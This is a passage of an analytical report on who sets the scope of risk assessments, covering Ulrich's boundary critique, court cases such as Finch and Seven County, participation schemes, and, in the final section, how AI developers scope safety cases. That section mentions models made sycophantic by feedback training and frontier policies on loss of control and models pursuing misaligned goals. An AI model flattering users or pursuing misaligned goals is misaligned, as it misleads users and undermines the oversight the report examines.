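This is a good reply to the view that agreements are conservative by nature, but it gives less help to a facilitator deciding whether to raise another objection. Smith and Midgley's argument is also philosophical, and they don't compare projects that leaned towards criticism with projects that leaned towards agreement. And the Venezuelan approach has proved less detached than its critics feared, since one member of the group, Ochoa-Arias, spent 25 years studying community organisation together with residents' associations.

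People can record a disagreement in the agreement itself. The families on the route might accept deliveries outside school hours, have their objection to road transport recorded in the same document, and set a date for reopening the issue. People can also return to criticism later, as Hart and Paucar-Caceres did in Peru when they applied Ulrich's questions to an earlier soft systems project on mining. Government and industry wanted more data-driven research, and Hart and Paucar-Caceres warned that this could push aside the views of community groups.

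### One method among several, or a demand on all of them

Systems thinkers also disagree about when boundary critique is needed. In 1984 Jackson and Keys sorted problems by how complex they are and how far the people concerned agree. They matched problems with agreed aims to engineering-style methods, and problems with rival views to soft methods. In 1991 Flood and Jackson built on this with Total Systems Intervention, a scheme for choosing methods. They assigned Ulrich's questions to coercive situations, where some people can impose their will on others.

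Ulrich (2003), in *Beyond methodology choice*, argued that boundary critique "must not be subordinated to methodology choice", because all critical inquiry depends on it. Suppose a hospital manager classifies a long waiting list as a scheduling problem with an agreed aim. He picks a scheduling method and never asks about patients whose doctors have stopped referring them. He needed to question his boundary before he could know what type of problem he had.

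The word "coercive" doesn't help him choose either. Ulrich defines coercion as conditions that give people unequal chances in a discussion, but Hutcheson, Morton and Blair point out that any management problem involving several people could qualify. Midgley defines coercion as the closing of debate, and argues that Ulrich's questions can't work there because they rely on debate. So the questions belong nearly everywhere on Ulrich's definition and nowhere on Midgley's. Midgley's conclusion seems too strong, since a challenger can ask a question publicly without the planner's cooperation, though powerful people may still ignore her.

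In a 1985 review of Ulrich's book, Jackson made the more practical objection that people often intervene successfully without an adequate model of the social system around the problem. A factory manager who wants to reorder the jobs on one machine probably doesn't need to discuss worldviews. Ulrich accepts that boundary critique isn't self-contained and is more useful alongside other approaches.

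Ulrich and Jackson seem to disagree less if we separate when to question the boundary from how long to spend on it. Ulrich seems right that somebody should question it before choosing a method, and Jackson seems right that this needn't take long when little depends on the boundary. The factory could spend ten minutes asking whether the new order affects anyone outside the machine room.

Other researchers are still revising the 1991 scheme, which critics attacked on political and scientific grounds. Its successors include "local systemic intervention" and "critical systems practice". Øgland and Evans (2025) argue in *A New Methodology in Support of Critical Systems Thinking* that these revisions missed key parts of the criticism, and they propose another version, "critical systems intervention".

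### What the published record contains

Most of the evidence comes from people describing their own projects. Of the 77 papers on Ulrich's framework that Hutcheson, Morton and Blair reviewed, some are purely theoretical and twelve are self-described action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. In *Change and improvement 50 years in the making*, Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite (2020) found 49 empirical studies of soft systems methodology (SSM) in healthcare. *Improving the mental health care process in response to Covid-19 pandemic* reports another search, which found 69 papers on the same subject.

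| Review | Subject | Papers | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutcheson, Morton and Blair | Ulrich's framework, all fields | 77 | 12 called action research |
| Augustsson and colleagues | SSM in healthcare | 49 | 43 case studies, 2 cross-sectional, 2 longitudinal, 2 experimental |
| *Improving the mental health care process in response to Covid-19 pandemic* | SSM in healthcare | 69 | About 86% case studies |

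The two healthcare searches probably found many of the same papers, so nobody should add them together.

Twenty of the 49 healthcare studies used SSM to structure a problem and propose improvements, without implementing any. Only five reported that improvements had been put into practice. The most striking result came from a critical care unit, where the share of patients who left alive with stable vital signs rose from 93.8% to 99.5%. But the researchers had combined SSM with mindfulness to introduce principles for highly reliable organisations, so nobody can tell how much SSM contributed. Researchers in another of the five studies developed a model of how a team should work. Three years later the team had adopted at least part of it and was working better, but the researchers said they couldn't determine whether SSM was the reason.

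Hutcheson, Morton and Blair single out a project against violence in Colombian schools as perhaps the most impactful use of Ulrich's framework. The project has reached more than a million people, but that figure doesn't measure whether violence fell. The team also used other methods alongside Ulrich's questions.

The reviewers don't count how many papers come from advocates of the method, but their lists suggest that many do. Ulrich wrote six of the eleven theoretical papers that Hutcheson, Morton and Blair name, and Goede co-wrote five of the twelve action research papers. Ulrich and Reynolds explain the method with two case studies, one by Reynolds and one from a project they both worked on. Hutcheson had himself applied the questions to farming in Scotland. It makes sense for people who know a method well to use it, and several of them report failures frankly, but they are still less likely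 than an outsider to conclude that it was a waste of time.

Hutcheson, Morton and Blair report no study that gave comparable groups different methods and measured the results. Some researchers they cite compare Ulrich's questions with SSM, but only in theory. Venter and Goede, for example, concluded that going straight to action, as SSM encourages, may hinder good solutions where coercion is present. That argument is about design and could be tested. Augustsson and colleagues found that researchers had used SSM in such different ways that it may be too early to judge its effectiveness.

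### Cost and who does the work

Hutcheson, Morton and Blair regard the slow pace of Ulrich's approach as a possible advantage where power is unequal. But it takes up participants' time, which is easy to underestimate if only the consultant charges for theirs. If 15 residents attend six evening meetings of two and a half hours, they give 225 hours of unpaid time, while the company's staff attend on salary. Residents also need time to learn the difficult terms in Ulrich's questions before they can use them. A facilitator can put the questions into plainer language, but then the group depends on the facilitator.

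It is easier for experts to do the whole exercise themselves, and many do. In 22 of the 49 healthcare studies, stakeholders only supplied information and the researchers ran the process. Thirty-five studies involved health professionals, but only 14 included patients, relatives or people representing them. Using Ulrich's questions doesn't prevent this. Mirhosseini and colleagues used them to structure 12 interviews about the risks of business software, and all 12 interviewees were experts on that software.

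Ulrich and Reynolds describe boundary critique as participatory rather than expert-driven, though Reynolds did much of the Botswana study alone. An expert working alone can still notice an omission that everyone else missed. A quick expert review may be enough for a small decision, as long as nobody later describes it as consultation.

### What a fair trial would measure

In HomeSound, nobody could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of talking to a philosopher and a social worker. A trial could separate them by varying both. Suppose 40 councils are each planning a change to a local service, and researchers assign ten at random to each of four groups:

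| | No outside participants | Outside participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 10 councils | 10 councils |
| Twelve questions | 10 councils | 10 councils |

All the groups would get the same amount of time and equally skilled facilitators. If the councils with outside participants did better whether or not they used the questions, most of the improvement would be due to the participants. With so few councils, the trial would detect only large differences.

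Augustsson and colleagues propose four kinds of outcome for SSM: whether people understood the problem better, whether they came up with improvements, whether anyone implemented these, and whether the changes did any good. For boundary critique, researchers should also record the harms each council overlooked, how affected people rated their treatment, the hours everyone spent and any harm caused by delay. Overlooked harms are hard to count fairly because the assessors have boundaries of their own. They could ask affected people to list possible harms before the trial starts, then add any others that appear over the following years.

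A cheaper experiment would use old projects whose harms are already known. Researchers could give teams the original documents for a dam, without naming it, and see whether teams using the twelve questions were more likely than the others to ask about silt. This would test whether the questions help people notice what a plan leaves out, but not whether a dam company would listen to those people.

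## Institutions that let outsiders contest the scope of a risk assessment

In many countries, the law requires an assessment of a large project's effects before officials approve it, and lets other people object that the assessment leaves something out. A dam company that could ignore a farmer's question about silt can't easily ignore a judge who can cancel its planning permission. At the scoping stage, somebody decides which effects, which alternatives and whose interests the assessment will cover. This puts a boundary judgment in writing, so outsiders can see it and dispute it.

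### How officials set the scope

In England, the steps for a project that needs an environmental impact assessment are roughly these:

1. The developer may ask the planning authority, usually the council, what the assessment should cover. It can also skip this step.
2. If asked, the council consults certain public bodies, such as the Environment Agency, and normally has five weeks to write a "scoping opinion". It doesn't have to consult residents.
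3. The developer writes the assessment report, called an environmental statement. If the council has given a scoping opinion, the developer has to base the statement on it.
4. The council publishes the statement, and anyone may comment for at least 30 days.
5. The council reaches a reasoned conclusion about the effects and takes it into account. It may still approve a harmful project.
6. Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to review the decision, normally within six weeks.

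The developer therefore proposes the scope and pays the consultants who write the statement. Residents can object at the fourth step that something is missing, but by then the developer has finished the studies. The council has to consider their comments and give the main reasons for its decision, but it doesn't have to answer each comment.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes a federal agency responsible for the environmental impact statement. Since a 2023 amendment, the agency must invite public comment on impacts and alternatives when it announces that it is preparing a statement, so residents can argue about the scope before the assessment is written. Regulations from 1978 also required agencies to respond to comments in the final statement, but the White House office that issued them withdrew them in 2025, and agencies now follow their own procedures.

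Two supreme courts have recently had to decide whether an authority had drawn the scope too narrowly. Both cases were about oil.

### Burning the oil from Horse Hill

A developer wanted to extract oil for 20 years from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey. As Lord Leggatt recounts in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the council first advised the developer to assess the global warming potential of the oil. The developer submitted a statement that covered only the greenhouse gases released at the site. The council nonetheless accepted the statement and gave permission in September 2019.

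The statement called the climate impact negligible. The site would emit about 140,000 tonnes over the life of the project, whereas burning the oil would release more than 10 million tonnes. Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council* (2024) puts the difference at nearly two orders of magnitude.

Sarah Finch, a local resident acting for a campaign group, challenged the decision. According to Essex Court Chambers' *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (2025), the courts at first refused to hear the claim, calling it "unarguable". On appeal she won the right to a hearing, then lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour by three votes to two.

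The lower courts had given different reasons. The High Court held that the burning was legally outside the assessment. The Court of Appeal held that each council could decide for itself whether the burning was an effect of the project. All five Supreme Court judges rejected the Court of Appeal's view, because it would let two councils give opposite answers about identical wells and both be right.

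The majority treated the question as one of cause and effect. Both sides agreed that the oil would inevitably be burnt, that the emissions would affect the climate and that they could be estimated with an established method. The legislation covers indirect effects and sets no geographical limit. The majority reasoned that refining the oil first didn't break the causal chain, because refining didn't change what the oil was for.

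Lord Leggatt cites a United Nations estimate that each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. This counters an argument the developer might have made, that if this oil stayed in the ground, somebody else would sell theirs. On that estimate, the net effect of Horse Hill would be at least 2 million tonnes of emissions, about 14 times the emissions at the site.

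The majority also limited its reasoning. The High Court judge had worried that a steelworks would have to assess every car and aircraft made from its steel. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of the case (2024), the majority thought it would not have to, because steel has many possible uses and an authority might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate is possible.

Lord Sales dissented, arguing that central government deals with downstream emissions through national policy, and that a local council would overstep its role by deciding based on its own views of them. This is a reasonable worry about who should decide, but the law required the council only to assess the emissions. It could still have followed national policy and approved the wells.

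### A railway and the oil it would carry

Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and wrote an environmental impact statement of over 3,600 pages. The Board studied the effects of the line itself, such as damage to wetlands. It mentioned that the railway could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyse either.

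The Board reasoned that it had no authority over future wells, that other agencies would have to approve them, and that nobody knew yet which refineries would take the oil. It added that it couldn't normally restrict what a railway carries. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains that American railways have a duty to carry all commodities. The Board approved the line in December 2021. A county in Colorado and several environmental organisations sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval.

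In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight US Supreme Court justices who took part sided with the Surface Transportation Board, but they split five to three over the reasons. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that an agency needn't assess separate projects, even when the project it is reviewing might foreseeably lead to them. The opinion also held that choosing a scope involves "fact-dependent, context-specific, and policy-laden choices", and that courts should accept those choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

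Under the majority's rule, the project's own indirect effects can still count in an assessment even if they happen far away or years later. The dam company from the earlier example would probably still have to consider a delta that sinks because the dam holds back silt, but it wouldn't have to consider factories that a city builds because the dam supplies cheap power.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, reached the same result on narrower grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) quotes her argument that the Board isn't responsible for harms it has no power to prevent. By law, the Board couldn't reject the railway over what oil companies would later do. Under her reasoning, an agency that could refuse a pipeline because of the gas inside it would presumably still have to consider that gas. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity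 to Clarify NEPA Law* prefers her reasoning because it ties the scope of review to what the agency has to decide.

Her rule is clear, but if each agency considers only the harms it can prevent, nobody may consider all the harms together.

### Who decides where the line goes

| | Finch | Seven County |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessment left out | Emissions from burning the oil | Full analysis of extra drilling and refining |
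| Votes | 3–2 | 8–0 on the result, 5–3 on the reasons |
| Certainty of the effect | Both sides agreed it was inevitable | The agency called future drilling speculative |
| Who settles the scope | The court, as a question of law | The agency, within broad limits |
| Consequence of a gap | The permission was unlawful | The approval may stand anyway |

Both courts accepted that environmental assessment is only a procedure and can't forbid a harmful project, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. Lord Leggatt reasoned that assessment exists to let the public debate a project with full knowledge of its environmental effects, so a large omission defeats its purpose. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a law meant to inform an agency shouldn't become a way for courts to block what the agency approves.

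Differences in the facts explain part of the disagreement. Oil on the railway would be burnt just as surely as oil from Horse Hill, but some of it was already leaving the basin by truck. It was uncertain how much extra oil would be extracted because of the railway. Even a court that followed Finch might have asked only for an estimate of that extra amount.

The courts also disagree about what kind of judgment scoping is. Justice Kavanaugh's "policy-laden choices" come close to Ulrich's idea of a boundary judgment, but Ulrich would ask why the agency should make these choices with so little challenge. The Finch majority avoided the issue by finding that the agreed facts allowed only one answer. Nobody in that case disputed the causal chain from extracting the oil to burning it, so the approach will help less where the parties disagree about such a chain.

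### What the rulings have changed

Finch soon affected other projects. In September 2024 the High Court cancelled permission for a new coal mine in Cumbria. In January 2025 a Scottish court held that the approvals for two offshore fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, were unlawful because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The companies had to apply again, and ministers could still approve the fields. A few months later the EFTA Court, which interprets European rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, took much the same view of such emissions in a Norwegian case.

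Within about five weeks of the Seven County ruling, several US federal departments issued new assessment procedures that drew on it. The Surface Transportation Board's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules in Favor of the STB* (2025) quotes the Board's chairman complaining that some people had turned NEPA into "an ideological weapon". Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor, told Michigan Public (2025) that the new rule broke with 50 years of practice. In *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta* (2025), he accuses the justices of undercutting NEPA on the basis of their own "common sense".

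Others think the lower courts deserved the rebuke. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, written by lawyers from a foundation that litigates against regulation, points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled for anyone bringing a NEPA challenge. It argues that the lower courts had turned a duty to study environmental effects into a tool for defeating projects.

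### The case for a narrow scope

The most familiar argument against letting outsiders contest scope is that it causes delay. The Board approved the railway in 2021, and by May 2025 construction still hadn't begun. Meanwhile trucks kept carrying the oil on narrow roads over mountain passes, which put the people who drive those roads at risk. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, written by lawyers who have represented the mining industry, describes an Alaskan gold mine that started production 17 years late because of reviews and litigation. The lawyers presumably chose an extreme case, so it doesn't show how long such delays typically are.

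If a court can cancel an approval because of one omission, the agency has a reason to include everything it can think of. Few residents will read a 3,600-page statement, so they may miss the effect that matters most to them. The 2023 amendment limited most statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation.

An agency that knows about track and bridges may be poor at predicting oil markets, and a bad estimate could mislead people more than an open statement that it made no estimate.

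These arguments are good, but not all of them apply to every omission. At Horse Hill, calculating the missing emissions figure would have taken little more than multiplying the mass of oil by a standard emission factor. Leaving it out saved almost no time, and the litigation lasted nearly five years. Leigh Day, the claimant's solicitors, report in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others* that the court also found no other pollution control regime would have prevented those emissions, and that the refining stage might not get an assessment of its own.

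A narrow scope seems easiest to defend when the omitted effect is hard to estimate, somebody else will examine it before it happens, and the authority says openly what it left out. In the railway case, the authority was open about what it left out, and the other two conditions came fairly close to being met. In the Horse Hill case, the omitted effect was not hard to estimate, and nobody else was going to examine it before it happened.

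### Old asbestos and a new chemicals law

In 2016 the US Congress amended its main chemicals law to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluate the risks of chemicals under their "conditions of use". These are the circumstances in which a chemical is intended, known or reasonably foreseen to be made, processed, distributed, used or thrown away. Before each evaluation the EPA must publish a scope that lists the hazards, exposures, uses and vulnerable groups it expects to consider, and the public can comment on a draft.

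In 2017 the EPA adopted a rule for these evaluations and said it would exclude "legacy" uses, those for which nobody still made or sold the chemical. Asbestos insulation was one example. Companies had stopped selling it, but it was still in the walls of millions of buildings, where firefighters or demolition workers might breathe the fibres.

A coalition of health and environmental groups challenged the rule in *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. EPA*. In November 2019 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously held that the EPA had to include these uses. Insulation in a wall is still in use, no matter who made it or when, and workers will eventually have to dispose of it. The court let the EPA leave out waste already thrown away, and it rejected or declined to decide the coalition's other objections.

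The EPA then evaluated asbestos in two parts. The first, in 2020, covered uses that were still commercially active. The second, in November 2024, covered old asbestos and concluded that it contributes to an unreasonable risk when people disturb it. So the successful challenge to the scope changed the agency's findings, though this took five years.

The dispute over scope hasn't ended. In 2024 the EPA adopted a rule that committed it to considering every condition of use and making a single risk determination for each chemical. In September 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to go back to choosing which uses to include and to judge each one separately. The argument is largely about how much choice the agency gets from the phrase "as determined by the Administrator" in the definition of "conditions of use". Outsiders who win a dispute over scope in court may have to defend the result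 when the administration changes.

### Paying outsiders to take part

Finch needed lawyers, and the asbestos challengers were organisations with their own lawyers. Most people who live beside a project have neither a lawyer nor an organisation to represent them. The best-known attempt to address this is Canadian.

In 1974 the Canadian government appointed Thomas Berger, a British Columbia judge, to inquire into a proposed pipeline to carry Arctic gas south along the Mackenzie valley. The pipeline companies had spent tens of millions of dollars on studies. At Berger's urging, the government paid native organisations, environmental groups, northern municipalities and local businesses about C$1.8 million to prepare their own cases, roughly a third of the inquiry's C$5.3 million cost.

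To receive funding, a group had to show that it represented an interest the inquiry ought to hear, that it would add something, that it had a record of concern for that interest, and that it lacked money of its own. It also had to explain how it would spend the funds and account for them afterwards. Berger made the parties disclose the studies they held, so the groups knew what they could dispute.

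The money paid for research as well as lawyers. Native organisations documented the land their members used for hunting and trapping, and hired experts to question the companies' experts. Berger also took the inquiry to 35 communities, where nearly a thousand people spoke.

The companies had applied to build one gas pipeline, but the inquiry also considered the oil pipeline that might follow it, the effect of both on people who lived by hunting, and unsettled native land claims. In 1977 Berger recommended a permanent ban on pipelines across the northern Yukon and a ten-year delay on any pipeline in the Mackenzie valley while the claims were settled. The government did not approve the valley route.

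It is hard to say how much of this was due to the funding. The government's guidelines already required Berger to consider a second pipeline, he was unusually willing to listen, and a rival route was available. The funding most clearly affected the evidence, since the land-use research and the opposing experts would probably not have reached the hearings without it.

Under a 1988 Ontario law, the money could come instead from the company proposing a project. Before certain public hearings, a panel could order the company to fund groups that opposed or questioned the project. The groups had to speak for a wider public interest and show that they couldn't pay for themselves. The company could treat this funding as a cost of seeking approval, like the fees of the consultants who argue for the project, though it may well resent financing its opponents. The province let the law lapse in 1996.

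Either way, whoever decides which groups deserve the money can leave people out, just as the planner can, and a group that doesn't exist yet can't apply.

### Panels that write the questions

Citizen panels are meant to bring in people who don't belong to the organised groups that funding helps. In the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology began in 1987, about 15 lay people spent two weekends learning about a subject and then wrote the questions that experts had to answer. They questioned the experts in public and drafted a report without the experts' involvement.

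Officials chose only the topic, and the panel controlled the scope. In most other consultations, officials asked for comments on an agenda. After the first conference, on gene technology, the Danish parliament left research on genetically modified animals out of a funding programme, as the panel had wanted, though members of parliament may also have had other reasons. The panel could not make parliament follow its advice. Its members also had no particular stake in the outcome, so a similar panel on a local project could overlook the few families most affected.

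In its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that agencies combine analysis with deliberation. Analysis uses systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, scientists and affected people discuss what to ask and what the answers mean. Many agencies at the time had scientists estimate a risk first and told the public about it afterwards.

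Scientific analysis and public deliberation were to alternate from the start. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a waste incinerator is safe. It plans to count only cancers, but at the first meeting residents might say they worry about asthma. The scientists then study asthma and report that the lorries serving the plant contribute more to it than the chimney does. At the next meeting the residents and officials might consider another site, which nobody would have discussed if the scientists had worked alone and studied only cancer from the chimney.

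Scoping can continue throughout a risk assessment instead of ending at the start. This would make the assessment slower, and an agency that has already chosen a site for an incinerator can hold all the meetings with outsiders without reconsidering that choice.

### Whether taking part changes the scope

Researchers have written a lot about public participation but have seldom measured its effect on scope. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford came closest to a systematic survey in *Democracy in Practice* (2002), coding 239 American cases of participation in environmental decisions. They found that the public often contributed values and information that affected decisions, and that a good process mattered more than the parties' initial hostility. They also noted that some groups reached agreement by leaving out awkward issues or people, which means participation can narrow a scope as well as widen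 it.

Their cases came from published reports, so failed or uneventful consultations that nobody wrote up are probably missing.

The proposed Great Whale hydroelectric project in northern Quebec provides more direct evidence. In the early 1990s, the bodies reviewing the project held hearings in Cree and Inuit communities before writing instructions for the assessment. According to Peter Mulvihill and Peter Jacobs (1998), the instructions then required the electricity company to consider how local people understood their land and its uses. Holding the hearings before the scope was set, which is not required in England, seems to have made the difference.

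Timing also matters. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) examined about 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before publishing its drafts, the agency was in contact with industry more than a hundred times as often as with public interest groups. The law gave everybody the same right to comment on the drafts, but by then industry had already spent months or years discussing their contents with the agency. The study covered rules rather than risk assessments, but the pattern doesn't seem peculiar to rules.

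### Four criteria for a channel

The cases suggest four things to check about any procedure that is supposed to let outsiders contest a scope.

Outsiders need the right to object, and standing to appeal if the authority ignores the objection. Finch could sue as a local resident. If only the developer could have appealed, the council would have had no reason to fear a challenge for leaving something out of the assessment.

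Outsiders' ability to contest the scope of an assessment depends on what information they get, and when. Lord Leggatt wrote that "you can only care about what you know about". Residents of Surrey at least had the council's first letter, which named the item missing from the assessment.

An objector needs time, advice and sometimes an expert. In England, an individual who loses an environmental case normally pays no more than £5,000 towards the other side's costs. This cap removes a large deterrent but doesn't cover the objector's own legal fees.

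Someone other than the assessor must have the power to widen the scope of the assessment.

| Channel | Standing | Information | Who pays | Power over the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English planning | Anyone may comment; people with a sufficient interest may sue | Statement, after the scope is set | Objectors, with capped liability | Courts can require a missing effect |
| US environmental statements | Anyone may comment; people facing harm may sue | Notice at the start, then usually a draft | Mostly objectors | Weak since Seven County |
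| US chemical evaluations | Anyone may comment; people facing harm may sue | Draft scope | Mostly objectors | Strong where the statute is clear |
| Berger inquiry | Groups with a recognised interest; residents at hearings | The parties' own studies | Government | The inquiry could widen its study, but only advise |
| Danish consensus conference | About 15 selected citizens | Briefings and questions to experts | State | The panel wrote the questions, but only advised |

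None of the five institutions is strong on all four. A failure on one can also make the others ineffective. The Utah objectors had standing, information and enough money to reach the Supreme Court, but they lost because the agency had the final say on scope. The villager in Guyana who asked who could afford a pump might have the right to sue but be unable to pay for the bus to the court.

An inquiry can have influence without formal power. Berger could only advise, but his inquiry was public and well reported, so a government that ignored him would have had to explain itself. If an advisory process got little publicity and nobody had to reply to it, its influence would depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever drew the boundary.

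## How AI developers bound a safety case and what falls outside

When an AI developer argues that a model is safe enough to release, it mostly chooses the scope of the argument itself. Setting that scope is harder than it is for a chemical store, because a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model may help a student with an essay, write software for a bank and advise a nurse. The developer has to decide whether its case covers only the model or also the products that other companies build on it, and whether it starts with training or with release. It also has to decide which harms are bad enough to count, whose misuse matters and how long the argument is supposed to hold.

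### The model, the product and the training run

Later work started from two papers published in 2024. Clymer and colleagues borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the paper tied each case to a "deployment window" and concentrated on decisions to release a model, though Clymer and colleagues thought the method could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), wanted developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. They counted design, training and fine-tuning as development, but excluded "downstream" developers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model.

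Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that this kind of work assesses what a model can do without considering the setting in which people use it. They discuss a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. A developer could thoroughly test whether its model helps people make weapons without learning anything about this danger.

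Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines four arguments, which cover ethics, the whole system around the model, models trained for a particular purpose, and general-purpose models. The ethics argument considers safety alongside privacy, fairness and people's freedom to decide for themselves. Whoever makes this argument also has to show how the people affected, or their representatives, could understand and accept the trade-offs. A hospital would then have to address whether its system works equally well for all patients, rather than leave that question to somebody else.

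It is hard to get all the evidence into one place. The model's developer has never seen the ward, and the hospital can't inspect how the model was trained. Each may assume that the other has checked for the dangerous recommendation when neither has. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that safety cases in general have been criticised because there is little robust evidence of how well they work as a form of regulation.

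Feakins and colleagues object to the other limit, the focus on release. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument. An AI developer that followed this practice would have to defend decisions such as its choice of training data or building a model whose reasoning is harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by the record of safety cases in other industries. That record no longer supports the researchers' safety cases if they drop those industries' methods.

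This criticism seems more justified for the research papers than for the companies' policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, found that developers planned to evaluate models during training and both before and after deployment. But a developer can test a model during training without arguing that the training run is safe for people outside the company.

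### Which harms, whose misuse and for how long

Most of these arguments concern only very large harms, and the minimum size varies. OpenAI has set one minimum in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to decide which dangerous abilities to track, and another in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

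| Where | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |

If criminals use a model in a cyberattack that costs $5 billion and kills nobody, the attack counts in the first and third rows but not in the second. If a model's bad medical advice kills 200 people, one at a time in different towns, the total is too low for the first two rows, and no single incident reaches 50 deaths. OpenAI could still count these deaths, because it gives the 2026 figures as part of a wider definition, but the figures alone don't require it to.

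Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when somebody can foresee billions of dollars in damage, and who decides this. In their example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse requests about weapons, but the training also makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter its users and agree with them. They write that the "risk owner" may accept this, although it is the users who are flattered.

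Developers also have to decide whose misuse to consider. OpenAI bases its tiers for biological weapons first on how much a model would help a novice with basic technical training, and then on how much it would help an expert. For the novice, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a dangerous model recently released by a rival can't make the next one look harmless by comparison. The four risks in the 2026 framework concern what malicious people might do with a model and what the model might do by itself. OpenAI doesn't discuss the possibility that it might deliberately use a model against other people's interests.

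The period a safety case covers is easy to overlook. OpenAI commits to considering every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It won't see an update as necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is considered similarly safe or safer. More training, a riskier use or a serious incident can prompt an earlier update. This makes sense for a model that the company runs on its own computers, but a developer that lets anyone download a model can't take the copies back when the safety argument expires.

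### The lists of tracked risks

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The companies' own lists overlap with these four risks but don't match them. In the table, the Anthropic column describes Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten, and the Google DeepMind column describes the September 2025 framework.

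| Risk | EU code | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Listed | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Tracked | Under investigation | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A source of loss of control | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
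| Loss of control | Listed | Several related abilities under research | Separate argument required | Early approach |
| Manipulation | Listed | Handled elsewhere | No threshold | Threshold |

The "separate argument" is the closest any of these companies came in 2025 to a safety case for the model's own conduct. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The requirement applied only once a model could do a certain amount of AI research.

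None of the lists has a heading for privacy, bias or job losses. Habli and colleagues would want at least privacy and bias included in the same argument as safety.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked persuasion among other risks (OpenAI, 2023). In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

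OpenAI also published five criteria for tracking a risk. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable in that form with older tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which of these persuasion fails. The last is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because a campaign that slowly shifts opinion is not instantaneous and other people can, in principle, answer it. But the same criterion would exclude almost any slow harm. Manipulation can also be hard to remedy in practice, since elections are rarely rerun when voters later learn they were manipulated.

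Five months later, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It said this built on its own research into how AI manipulates people. Anthropic said it recognised the risk of highly persuasive models but didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. The companies therefore disagreed mainly about whether anyone could assess the risk properly, and each decided on that basis whether to include it.

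Harmful manipulation returned in OpenAI's 2026 framework, which the company wrote partly to comply with the EU code. The framework has three tiers for each of the other risks but none for this one, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. That is plausible, since an operation may involve hundreds of accounts, and a test in which a model argues with volunteers wouldn't reveal them. But without tiers, OpenAI hasn't said how persuasive a model would have to be before the company held it back. OpenAI (2026) also says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that framework still excludes persuasion.

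### One framework under the twelve questions

The table applies the "is" form of Ulrich's questions to the Frontier Governance Framework.

| Question | What OpenAI writes | Where the document is silent |
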